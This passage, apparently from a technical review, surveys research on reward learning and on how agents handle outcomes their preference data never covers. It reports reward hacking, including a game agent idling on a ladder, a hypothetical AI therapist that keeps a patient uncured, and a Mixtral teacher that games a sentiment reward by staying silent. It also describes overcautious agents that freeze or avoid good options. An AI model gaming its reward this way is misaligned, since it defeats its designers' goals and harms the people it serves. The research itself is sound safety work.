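| Drives straight towards the goal | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives away and collects the coin | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Enters the tunnel, is lucky and drives on | −2 | 2 | +6 |

Someone who chooses by partial return picks the coin, one who chooses by regret (where lower is better) picks the direct route, and one who chooses by the change in expected return picks the tunnel. If a learner assumes the wrong model, it will misread what the person wants. Regret and the change in expected return always agree when outcomes don't depend on chance. The differences matter for longer tasks, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that all three models largely coincide when a language model gives a single reply.

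A person's forecast can also be wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid, where every step has a reward of -1. Clip A shows one step, which ends at the left edge, and clip B shows two steps towards the treasure. A viewer prefers A because she wrongly thinks a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure. A learner that uses the regret model assumes she knows the map, so it concludes that she wants something at the left edge.

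Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by its rewards plus $V(s_T)$, where $V$ is the viewer's own estimate, right or wrong, of the value of what comes next. The learner fits both the rewards and $V$ to her choices. It can tell them apart because rewards count at every step of a clip and $V$ counts only at the end. They prove that the fitted rewards express what she wants even if her forecasts are wrong. The proof assumes that some reward function describes her preferences over complete futures, that she judges each clip by the future she imagines after it, and that a clip's final state has no permanent effect on how often each state occurs in that imagined future. The last assumption is a poor fit for irreversible outcomes, such as the death of the fish.

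### When a means becomes an end

Most learners still assume partial return, so they can mistake people's expectations of future reward for immediate reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show how this happens in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state, and their choices depend on how promising the resulting states look. A learner that assumes partial return will conclude that the more promising state is more rewarding in itself. With unlimited data of this kind, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward function equals the long-run value function plus a constant.

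This may not be harmless, even though an agent that earns rewards for promising states should make progress towards the goal. The paper's example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives −1 and the terminal goal gives a large reward, $M$. At each step, an agent that tries to leave the common state has a small probability $\epsilon$ of reaching the instrumental goal. There it can stay, or move on to the terminal goal, which sends it back to the common state.

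With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$, the best policy always tries to move on. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Now suppose the learner mistakes value for reward. Relative to the common state, the terminal goal has a long-run value of 19.8, and the instrumental goal, which is one step from the prize, has a value of 18.6. Staying at the instrumental goal then appears to earn 18.6 per step, while the full cycle appears to earn (18.6 + 19.8)/102, or about 0.38. The agent therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

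A much smaller error is enough. If the learner gets the other two rewards right but assigns the instrumental goal a reward of 0.2, 1% of the prize, staying there still looks slightly better than the cycle. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed share of value into the reward, however small, leads to the worst policy if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

In the aquarium, the instrumental goal could be to move the fish into a bucket so the robot can clean the tank. People might approve of a clip that ends with the fish in the bucket because they expect the robot to clean the tank and put the fish back. A robot that treats this approval as a reward has a reason to leave the fish in the bucket.

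This requires a reward that the agent can't collect often and a promising but unrewarding state where it can wait. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 study in which an agent trained with learned rewards on the video game Montezuma's Revenge stayed at the top of a ladder indefinitely. The ladder was on the way to a key that completes the level, after which the agent could earn nothing more. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns rewards when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It might repeat that exercise forever, because a cured patient would stop coming.

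Their theorem about small errors covers only the three-state example, and they expect learned rewards to rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value in practice. The game agent that got stuck is better evidence that the problem is real, though it doesn't show how common the problem is outside games.

### Changing how people answer

A designer can change the learner's model to fit people, or try to get people to answer in the way the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the second approach with a simulated delivery vehicle. They taught participants the exact rewards, then asked them to compare pairs of clips. They aimed to change how people used those rewards to judge a clip, without changing what those people wanted.

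| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | significant | significant |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | significant | significant |
| Teach it on one task and test on another | 10 | significant | none |
| Change only the question | 9 | small but significant | not significant |

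The first intervention is only a proof of concept, because it requires the true reward function that the learner is trying to find. In the last intervention, researchers asked some participants "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and asked the control group which path they preferred. When the researchers added tunnels with random exits, a question meant to make people judge by the change in expected return significantly shifted their answers towards regret. Regret may have failed to transfer to a new task because of fatigue, since participants found it harder to stay focused, but people's untrained answers were already close to the regret model.

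The learned reward functions also usually improved, leading to near-optimal behaviour more often. The clearest exception was the group that learned to calculate partial return. Their answers fitted the model closely, but the resulting reward functions did comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to how much partial return leaves undetermined.

Most groups were small, and the significance tests compared individual answers, many of which came from the same person, so the evidence is weaker than the number of answers suggests. The approach could still help with the fish in the bucket, since someone who considers only immediate outcomes has no reason to approve of that clip. But the participants knew what everything in the simulation was worth, so the experiments didn't test whether a different question would help people judge an outcome they have never considered.

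## What happens if unknown outcomes are assumed to be bad?

A learner that can't tell what an unfamiliar outcome is worth can assume it is bad. People may do something similar when they turn down a job at a college they know nothing about. With this default, the cleaning robot would leave the aquarium pump alone even though nobody had mentioned the fish. But the robot has to recognise which outcomes its data doesn't cover and then plan as if they will turn out badly, and inverse reward design combines these two steps.

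### Treating a written reward as evidence

Alice, the engineer in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, wrote a reward function for a world of grass and dirt, and her robot then encountered lava. Inverse reward design works backwards from the weights she wrote, $\tilde w$, to the weights she might have wanted, $w^*$. It assumes that she tends to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the training world:

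$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average features of the paths the robot takes in training when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The posterior is then

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

where $Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward function that Alice could have written.

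Suppose the training paths contain, on average, one target, eight squares of dirt and no lava. The weight on lava is multiplied by 0, so it has no effect on the numerator. It has no effect on $Z$ either, because no reward function could have led the robot to lava in a world without any. Lava weights of −100 and +100 fit the training data equally well, so the robot's belief about lava stays at its prior, like the cleaning robot's belief about the aquarium.

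Calculating $Z$ exactly would mean planning a path for every reward function Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In one, they used a random sample of those reward functions. In the other, they applied a standard method for learning from demonstrations, as if Alice had demonstrated $\beta$ paths with features $\tilde\phi$.

The posterior doesn't protect the robot by itself. With a symmetric prior, a robot that plans with the average will still walk straight through lava. The researchers therefore drew a set of candidate reward functions from the posterior and used worst-case planning. (People who use the security level as their reference point also look for the best result they can guarantee, but they count gains and losses from it and may still choose something riskier.)

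### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. Lava appeared only in the test maps, which were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The paper measures how often a robot using inverse reward design touched lava, compared with one that took the written reward literally.

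In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the written reward had never been tested on it. A second version gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot relied on whichever sensor the written reward weighted more heavily. The cautious robot considered candidate rewards based on each sensor, so it went to the target that both sensors recognised. Inverse reward design reliably reduced contact with lava in both versions.

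The harder versions had no lava feature. Instead, each square produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. In one condition, the researchers fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of familiar terrain, with targets scored at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. The fitted reward gave lava arbitrary scores, but other rewards that fitted the training world equally well gave lava low scores, so the cautious robot still avoided it. In the other condition, a classifier labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. It could mistake lava for a target, and every method did much worse.

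These results show that a robot can avoid something its designer forgot, even without a feature for it, but not that the robot remained useful. The researchers counted only contact with lava, so a robot that paced on safe ground would have had a perfect score. The unknown terrain was also always harmful, which favours any method that assumes the unknown is bad.

### Three places to put zero

Worst-case planning depends on where each candidate's zero is set, so the paper's appendix compares three choices: the initial state, the average training features $\tilde\phi$, and a normaliser over all available paths. The normaliser is $c_i$ from the earlier worst-case example and is usually close to the score of the best path.

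Suppose two candidates remain. The first gives 10 points for the target, −1 for each square of grass and −20 for lava. The second gives 4 for the target, −3 for grass and +20 for lava. A typical training path crossed one square of grass to reach the target, so it scores 9 under the first candidate and 1 under the second. The test map offers three options, and the last three columns give each option's worst score under each rule.

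| Option | First candidate | Second candidate | Zero at initial state | Zero at training average | Zero at normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | **0** | −9 | −24 |
| Cross two squares of grass to the target | 8 | −2 | −2 | **−3** | −26 |
| Cross one square of lava to the target | −10 | 24 | −10 | −19 | **−18** |

Each rule picks a different option. If the initial state's reward is set to zero, the robot stays put, because staying is the only option that can't score below zero. This is a form of the status quo default, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider it desirable when the robot is very unsure of its reward.

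When zero is set at the training average, staying put counts as a loss, because the robot would have reached a target in training. It therefore crosses the grass, since that path most resembles what it did in training. This is a form of the expectation default, where the expected level is what Alice would have seen if she had watched her reward function being used in training.

With zero at the normaliser, the robot walks into the lava. Under the second candidate, lava is the best thing on the map, and avoiding it means missing at least 24 points. This rule counts a missed opportunity as a loss, so it gives a possible large gain from an unknown outcome as much weight as a possible large loss. If the second candidate gave lava +5 instead of +20, the robot would stay where it is. The rule is therefore cautious only if the prior limits how good an unknown outcome could be.

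In the researchers' preliminary comparison, the training average did best. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps. Although the test maps contained a new terrain, the robot could usually still find a path like those it took in training. The researchers expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

That explanation limits what we can conclude from Lavaland. The test maps were still 95% familiar, so the agent could nearly always copy a familiar path. A cleaning robot moved from one house to another might also have familiar behavior to copy, but one moved to a chemistry laboratory might not. If nothing there resembles its training, this rule makes it pick whatever falls least short of its old routine, which could be worse than staying put. Comparing against the initial state instead works only if staying put is safe.

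Another choice had an even larger effect than the reference point. The planner can find the worst candidate for a whole path $\xi$, or separately for each state $s_t$ along it:

$$\max_{\xi}\,\min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(\xi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{\xi}\,\sum_t \min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(s_t)$$

Suppose a path crosses one square of lava and one of ice, and the planner has drawn two candidates. One gives lava −10 and ice +10, and the other gives the reverse. The whole path scores 0 under both, so the first planner detects no danger. The second planner takes the worst score for each square, −10, and so scores the path at −20. The first planner would also have scored the path at −20 if the sample had included a candidate that rated both terrains at −10. The researchers suggest that the second planner was much more robust because it needs only one pessimistic candidate for each kind of terrain, whereas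 the first needs a single candidate that is pessimistic about all of them.

### Measuring against a demonstrator

The minimum over sampled candidates tends to fall as the sample grows. Suppose the robot's belief about an unknown square is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. The worst of 10 samples will be about −15 on average, and the worst of 1,000 about −32. If crossing the square saves 20 points, the robot will typically cross it with 10 samples and avoid it with 1,000, even though it has learned nothing new about the square.

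Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replace the minimum with the average over the worst few percent of cases, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the worst 5%, this would be about −21 in the example, however many samples the robot drew. They then mix it with the ordinary average:

$$\max_\pi\;\; \lambda\,E[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

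Here $R$ is the uncertain reward function and $\psi$ measures how well plan $\pi$ does under it. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent considers only the average, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the bad cases. Brown and colleagues would use a low $\lambda$ for a car that sees a strange object on the road, and a higher one for a vacuum cleaner that detects a strange pattern on the floor.

In one test, a factory could replace machine parts at a known typical cost or leave them to age at an uncertain one. Leaving them was cheaper on average but carried a small risk of very high costs for old machines. The agent with $\lambda = 1$ never replaced anything, while the agent with $\lambda = 0$ always replaced parts in the oldest machines. Intermediate settings did slightly worse on average than $\lambda = 1$ but much better in the bad cases.

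The method allows $\psi$ to be either the plan's total reward or its baseline regret, which is that total minus what a human demonstrator earned under the same reward function. Baseline regret uses the features of the person's demonstrations as its reference point, much as the Lavaland experiment used the training average $\tilde\phi$. An agent that exactly matches the demonstrator's features scores 0 under every candidate reward function, so a fully cautious agent will deviate from those features only if it expects to beat the demonstrator even in the bad cases.

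Brown and colleagues compared the two choices on a grid of red and white squares. The agent saw one demonstration, which stayed on white squares and left the grid at the bottom right corner. It then had to find a route from the top right, where a shortcut crossed a red square. The demonstration suggested that red was worse than white, but not by how much.

Suppose the shortcut crosses one red and one white square, the long way crosses five white squares, and the demonstrator crossed four white squares. One candidate assigns a penalty of 1 to each white square and 10 to each red square, while the other assigns 5 to white and 6 to red.

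| Route | Total reward under each candidate | Worst total | Regret score under each candidate | Worst regret score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −11 and −11 | **−11** | −7 and +9 | −7 |
| Long way | −5 and −25 | −25 | −1 and −5 | **−5** |

The agent that looks at total reward takes the shortcut, because the long way would be terrible if white squares carried a large penalty. The agent that looks at regret takes the long way, because that penalty would have lowered the demonstrator's reward too and so adds little regret. Brown and colleagues found the same pattern. With $\lambda = 0$, which made both agents fully cautious, the one based on total reward crossed the red square and the one based on regret avoided red altogether. They treated the unfamiliar square differently only because they used different reference points.

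*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to tasks with continuous movement. The extended method did better than other imitation methods when the demonstrations were ambiguous.

A more recent method also uses existing behaviour as zero. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward has a correlation of $r$ with the written one in the situations that an existing policy encounters. They plan for the worst reward function that meets this condition, and require all the candidates to give the existing policy the same average score. In units of the true reward's standard deviation, a new plan is then guaranteed to improve on the existing policy by at least

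$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D - g^2}$$

where $g$ is its improvement on the written reward, also in standard deviations, and $D$ measures how differently it behaves. With $r = 0.6$ and $g = 1$, a plan with $D = 1.25$ is guaranteed to gain 0.2. With $D = 2$ the formula gives −0.2, so the plan could do harm. If the plan enters a situation that the existing policy never reaches, nothing limits how bad the true reward could be there, and the guarantee disappears.

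### Sending the unknown to a halt state

An offline agent can assume the worst about whatever its log doesn't cover, without a list of reward functions. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains four neural networks on the log to predict what each action will lead to. If the four predictions for an action differ by more than a threshold, the method marks the action as unknown. The agent then plans in an imaginary world where every unknown action leads to a permanent halt state, with a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step.

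Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, each step counts for 1% less than the one before, and $\kappa$ is 1. The halt state is then worth −100, the lowest total possible. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, apart from errors in the learned model, a plan is never worth less in reality than in the imaginary world. If it first enters unknown territory at step $T$, it can be worth up to $200 \times 0.99^T$ more in reality, which is about 73 points for $T = 100$. If it never enters unknown territory, the two values are the same.

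Assuming the worst about unknown outcomes clearly helped in tests with simulated walking robots. The method had the best results in 12 of the 20 tests, compared with 5 for the next best method. Without the halt state, the agent learned well at first but often got worse after a few hundred rounds of training, apparently because it had begun to exploit errors in its model.

Choosing the size of the penalty raises the problem of zero again. Kidambi and colleagues took the lowest reward in the log and subtracted 30, 50, 100 or 200. They chose such settings by testing the agent in the real simulator, which a value learner could not safely do with outcomes that might be disastrous. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead describes a halt state with a reward of 0. That is pessimistic if ordinary rewards are positive, but if they are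 negative, it creates the same termination bias as in imitation learning, and the agent will seek out unknown outcomes to reach the halt state.

A sharp cut-off also treats slightly unfamiliar actions like completely unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues contrast MOReL with MOPO, which subtracts a penalty that grows with uncertainty. Suppose an action is worth 10 points and its uncertainty is 3. If MOPO subtracts 2 points per unit of uncertainty, the action still scores 4 and the agent may take it. With a cut-off at 2.5, MOReL would send the agent to the halt state.

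A more basic problem for a value learner is that MOReL detects uncertainty about what will happen, not about what people want. Kidambi and colleagues assume that the reward function is known. If all four networks correctly predict that unplugging the pump will stop the water from circulating, the method would mark the action as known, even if the preference data never addresses that outcome. To detect unaddressed outcomes, an agent would have to compare candidate reward functions instead, as inverse reward design does.

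### Missing what is good

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids potentially good things as well as bad ones, "like a giant pot of gold". They expect the solution will be to ask the designer about such things. Until the designer answers, the robot will keep avoiding the gold, so it will never collect evidence that avoiding it was a mistake.

The usual guarantee for cautious offline agents doesn't help here. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), such an agent can do nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well. Suppose a robot values using a wet mop at 6, give or take 1, and a steam cleaner at 9, give or take 5. The cautious robot compares the low ends, 5 and 4, and uses the wet mop. If the steam cleaner is really worth 14, the robot loses at least 7 points per room. The possible loss is small only if the data covers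 the best option well, and by definition the data doesn't cover unaddressed outcomes well. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also says that a pessimistic agent avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value might be high.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an idea of what this costs. They used 100 random grid worlds of 64 squares, with demonstrations that covered at most 25 of them. They compared plans that maximised the average over the posterior with plans that maximised the average over its worst tenth. On their scale, random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible behaviour scores 100 under the true reward. These results use their most accurate method of computing the posterior:

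| Plan | True reward | Average over the posterior | Average over the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Best in the worst tenth | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Best under the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

Caution lowered the average result by 4.4 points and improved the bad cases by 2.2, a gain smaller than the standard error of either figure. With a faster but less accurate method, it lowered the average by 16.8 points and improved the bad cases by 0.7. In the last row, the plan that was actually best looks about as bad as wandering at random when judged by its worst tenth, because it crosses squares that the demonstrations never covered. Those squares were not designed to be harmful, so there was no reason to expect a cautious agent to be right about them.

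Caution helped much more when the agent's beliefs were poor. An older method that was overconfident about the rewards scored −22.2 under the true reward when it planned for the average and 36.7 when it planned for the worst tenth. The case for pessimism is therefore stronger when the agent's probabilities are unreliable.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) questions whether offline agents need the penalty at all. In its simplest example, an agent can pull one of two levers 100 times. In the logged data, the first lever pays out half the time and the second is never pulled. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always pulls the first lever and wins about 50 times. Suppose another agent tries the second lever 10 times and then keeps whichever is better. If the second lever pays out 90% of the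 time, this agent wins about 90 times, 40 more than the first agent. If the second lever pays out 10% of the time, this agent wins about 46 times, 4 fewer than the first.

Ni and colleagues built a practical agent on this principle and tested it on 33 datasets. It roughly matched the leading cautious methods overall, set new records on 7 datasets, and did best where the logged behaviour was poor. But the agent with the levers sees every payout and can go back to the first lever. A robot that unplugs the pump might not learn what its owner thinks until the fish are dead, and a robot that enters lava can't try again. The lever experiment is therefore good evidence against pessimism about small, reversible outcomes whose value the agent can observe, but much weaker evidence against pessimism about the outcomes that worry safety researchers.

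### When nothing is familiar

A cautious agent may also fail to do its job. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, saw a mild version in grid worlds, where cautious agents preferred to stay near their starting square. He calls the general problem "blindness to success".

Freezing is at least safe if the agent has somewhere safe to stop. If every option is new, including doing nothing, assuming that the unknown is bad no longer distinguishes between them. The planner then uses its prior to estimate how bad each option could be and ranks them accordingly. A self-driving car that encounters its first flood at speed has no familiar option, so penalising every unfamiliar option equally doesn't help it choose.

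Some forms of caution can make an agent prefer harm. One of Liampas's planners subtracts the variance of the possible rewards from their average. Suppose one action is certain to be worth −5, while another is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. The second averages 5 with a variance of 25, so it scores −20, and the planner chooses the certain harm. Liampas warns that large penalties can cause this, but in this example the penalty is just the variance. A worst-case planner would avoid the mistake, since the second action's worst result is 0.

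### The list of candidates

Every method that plans over candidate reward functions depends on which ones the designer includes. If the list is too broad, it will contain some function under which almost any action is terrible. Liu, Sun and Zheng therefore tried limiting their candidates to weighted sums of known features. These agents did better than unrestricted ones when the worst case came from the same restricted set. When the researchers judged them on features missing from training, their performance declined, while the unrestricted agents' performance barely changed. The restriction had made the agents less cautious about outcomes that nobody had thought of.

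If the list of candidate reward functions leaves out the true one, the worst case on the list may not be bad at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that detects terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, and whose candidates are weighted sums of those three numbers. Probably no such sum represents what Alice wants. Suppose grass is pure green, lava is pure red, and a target is half red and half green. If the robot has learned that grass is worth −0.2 and a target +1, every candidate that fits must give lava a value of +2.2. The candidates leave no uncertainty about lava, so the worst-case planner sends the robot into it.

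## What do language models do where their preference data is silent?

Developers usually build a chat assistant in stages. They first pretrain a network to predict text. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a reward model learns from the comparisons to score any answer. Further training pushes the assistant towards high-scoring answers and penalises it for straying from an earlier version of itself, the reference policy. The reward model and the penalty each supply a default value for outcomes that the comparisons missed, so nobody has to choose one.

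### A score for every answer

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so pretraining influences how it scores unfamiliar answers where the preference comparisons are uninformative.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined 10 leading reward models built on either Gemma or Llama, two families of language models. They had each model score its entire vocabulary as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers had already noticed a disagreement between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favored versions of "Freedom".

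The pattern held more widely. Of the ten words that reward models built on Gemma scored highest, on average five were about relationships and none were about individual achievement. For reward models built on Llama, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. Even before preference training, the underlying language models differed in the same way in how likely they were to produce such words. The difference appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, and it was hard to remove.

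One-word answers are a narrow test, and the differences were medium-sized, but they show where a reward model's default values come from. The model does something like averaging over its prior beliefs, which is one version of the expectation default. No designer chose this prior, which is a by-product of predicting text.

### What the penalty does

The final stage of training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

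$$E_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which KTO uses as its reference point, measures how far the new policy has moved. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the well-known solution:

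$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore reweights the answers that the reference policy would have given.

If every answer to a prompt gets the same score, the exponential is the same for all of them and cancels with $Z(x)$. The new policy then equals the reference policy, so the assistant behaves as it did before. This is the status quo default, where the status quo is a way of behaving.

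Usually, though, an unfamiliar answer competes with familiar ones, so its default score matters a lot. Suppose a familiar answer scores 2, and the reference policy gives it 99% of the time and an unfamiliar answer the other 1%.

| Score of the unfamiliar answer | Its new probability, $\beta = 1$ | Its new probability, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 17% | 80% |

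The assistant keeps its old behaviour only if the unfamiliar answer scores about the same as the familiar one. If the reward model overrates the unfamiliar answer by 3 points, a weak penalty won't stop it from replacing the familiar one.

The penalty does limit the damage. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) shows that if all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, no answer's probability can change by more than a factor of $e^{2B/\beta}$. With $B = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, that factor is about 55, so an answer the reference policy gives one time in a million will stay rare. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the factor to over $10^{17}$, which makes the limit useless. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its score.

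### When the reference policy is only guessing

That last guarantee helps only if the reference policy rules out things people would never do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a good imitator can't rule them out in a situation it has never seen.

They give a small example in which a policy is close to an imitator but not to the person being imitated. Suppose a trusted person never insults anyone, while an imitator and a newly trained policy each insult people 1% of the time. The imitator is close to the person by the measure normally used to train imitators (a divergence of about 0.01), and the new policy's divergence from the imitator is zero. But the new policy's divergence from the person is infinite, because it does something the person never does.

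The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every program that could be producing the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data so far, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some unprecedented event happens, and from then on does whatever maximises the agent's reward. Both programs fit the data equally well because the event has never happened. This is the same problem as the aquarium example, except that it concerns how a person would act rather than what she values.

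If the longer program needs $\Delta$ extra bits, the imitator must give it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. An agent that switches to maximising reward after the event then incurs a total penalty of at most $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues. With $\Delta = 20$, the imitator assigns this switch a probability of about one in a million, yet the agent's total penalty is at most 20 bits. $\Delta$ is small if it takes little code to describe the reward, the event and one number used in the search for a good policy.

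More training data barely helps, because it can only add examples of simple events that were previously unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred increases extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is a concern only if maximising the reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume it is, partly because of the omitted-attributes theorem. Since nobody can build the ideal imitator, they looked for the same behaviour in a real language model, Mixtral. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher talking to a student, also played by Mixtral, and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. Its penalty budget for each conversation was fixed at either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits).

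With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the program that measured sentiment gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so the agent could fit many of them into a conversation. Most of the penalty fell on the first few turns, because Mixtral itself predicts more silence once a conversation has gone quiet. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward silence but less completely. Another language model judged the untrained Mixtral to be the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

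A budget of 10 nats lets an agent do something the reference policy would do in about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. So the agent was within its budget relative to Mixtral, but it was probably more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates.

The harm was mild, and the experiment had only a few training runs. It also didn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple to describe, which the theorem requires. But it confirms that an agent can incur most of its penalty at the start and then behave very differently from the reference policy with almost no further penalty. This was worthwhile because an empty reply received a neutral score, a default that nobody had thought about.

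Cohen and colleagues propose that the imitator give each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the person, instead of the average. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%, the new reference policy gives it 0%, and any finite limit on the penalty rules the action out. As long as the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the penalty is at least as strict as one measured against the person herself. The probabilities no longer add up to one, and the imitator asks for help with probability equal to the shortfall. This approach treats unknown behaviour as bad, which is stricter than the ordinary status quo default. Nobody yet knows how to compute the new reference policy for a large model.

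### Marking down unfamiliar answers

Another approach makes the reward model's scores pessimistic without changing the reference policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and a program picks the one with the highest score. As $N$ grows, so does the chance that at least one bad answer gets a high score from the reward model.

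Their method, called caution, trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The second network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it learned from, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The final score is

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \times (\text{prediction error})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the caution. The researchers trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then tested the method on those problems, on harder maths (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $N$, followed by the percentage at $N = 512$.

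| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Assuming that unknown answers are bad helped on every test. But on the two harder tests, where the reward model was least reliable, ignoring it and picking the most familiar answer worked best. The second network learned what is familiar from the language model's own typical answers, so this policy amounts to the status quo default.

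The measure of familiarity has to track the relevant features of an answer. When the second network learned to predict a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K at $N = 512$ never rose above 74.9%. Making the second network more powerful didn't help either, apparently because its predictions became accurate on unfamiliar answers too.

Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model's favourite among 1,000 answers was long, wrong and in the wrong format. Caution moved it down to 996th place, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to the format. The language model also had only 3 billion parameters, and every question had a correct answer. For a value learner, the method has the same weakness as MOReL, because a sentence recommending that the robot unplug the pump contains nothing unusual, even if no one has ever rated the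 outcome.

### One formula for several kinds of pessimism

Many developers estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained slightly differently. They then need a rule for turning several scores into one. The usual options are the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are special cases or approximations of

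$$\tilde r = -\beta \log E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

They derive it by imagining an adversary who can change the probabilities of the different scores but incurs a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If $\beta$ is large, the adversary can change little and the result is close to the average. If $\beta$ is near zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score.

Suppose eight reward models give an answer 5 and two give it −5. The average is 3, and the variance is 16.

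| $\beta$ | Formula | Average minus variance$/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | −3.4 | −5 |
| 0.5 | −4.2 | −13 |

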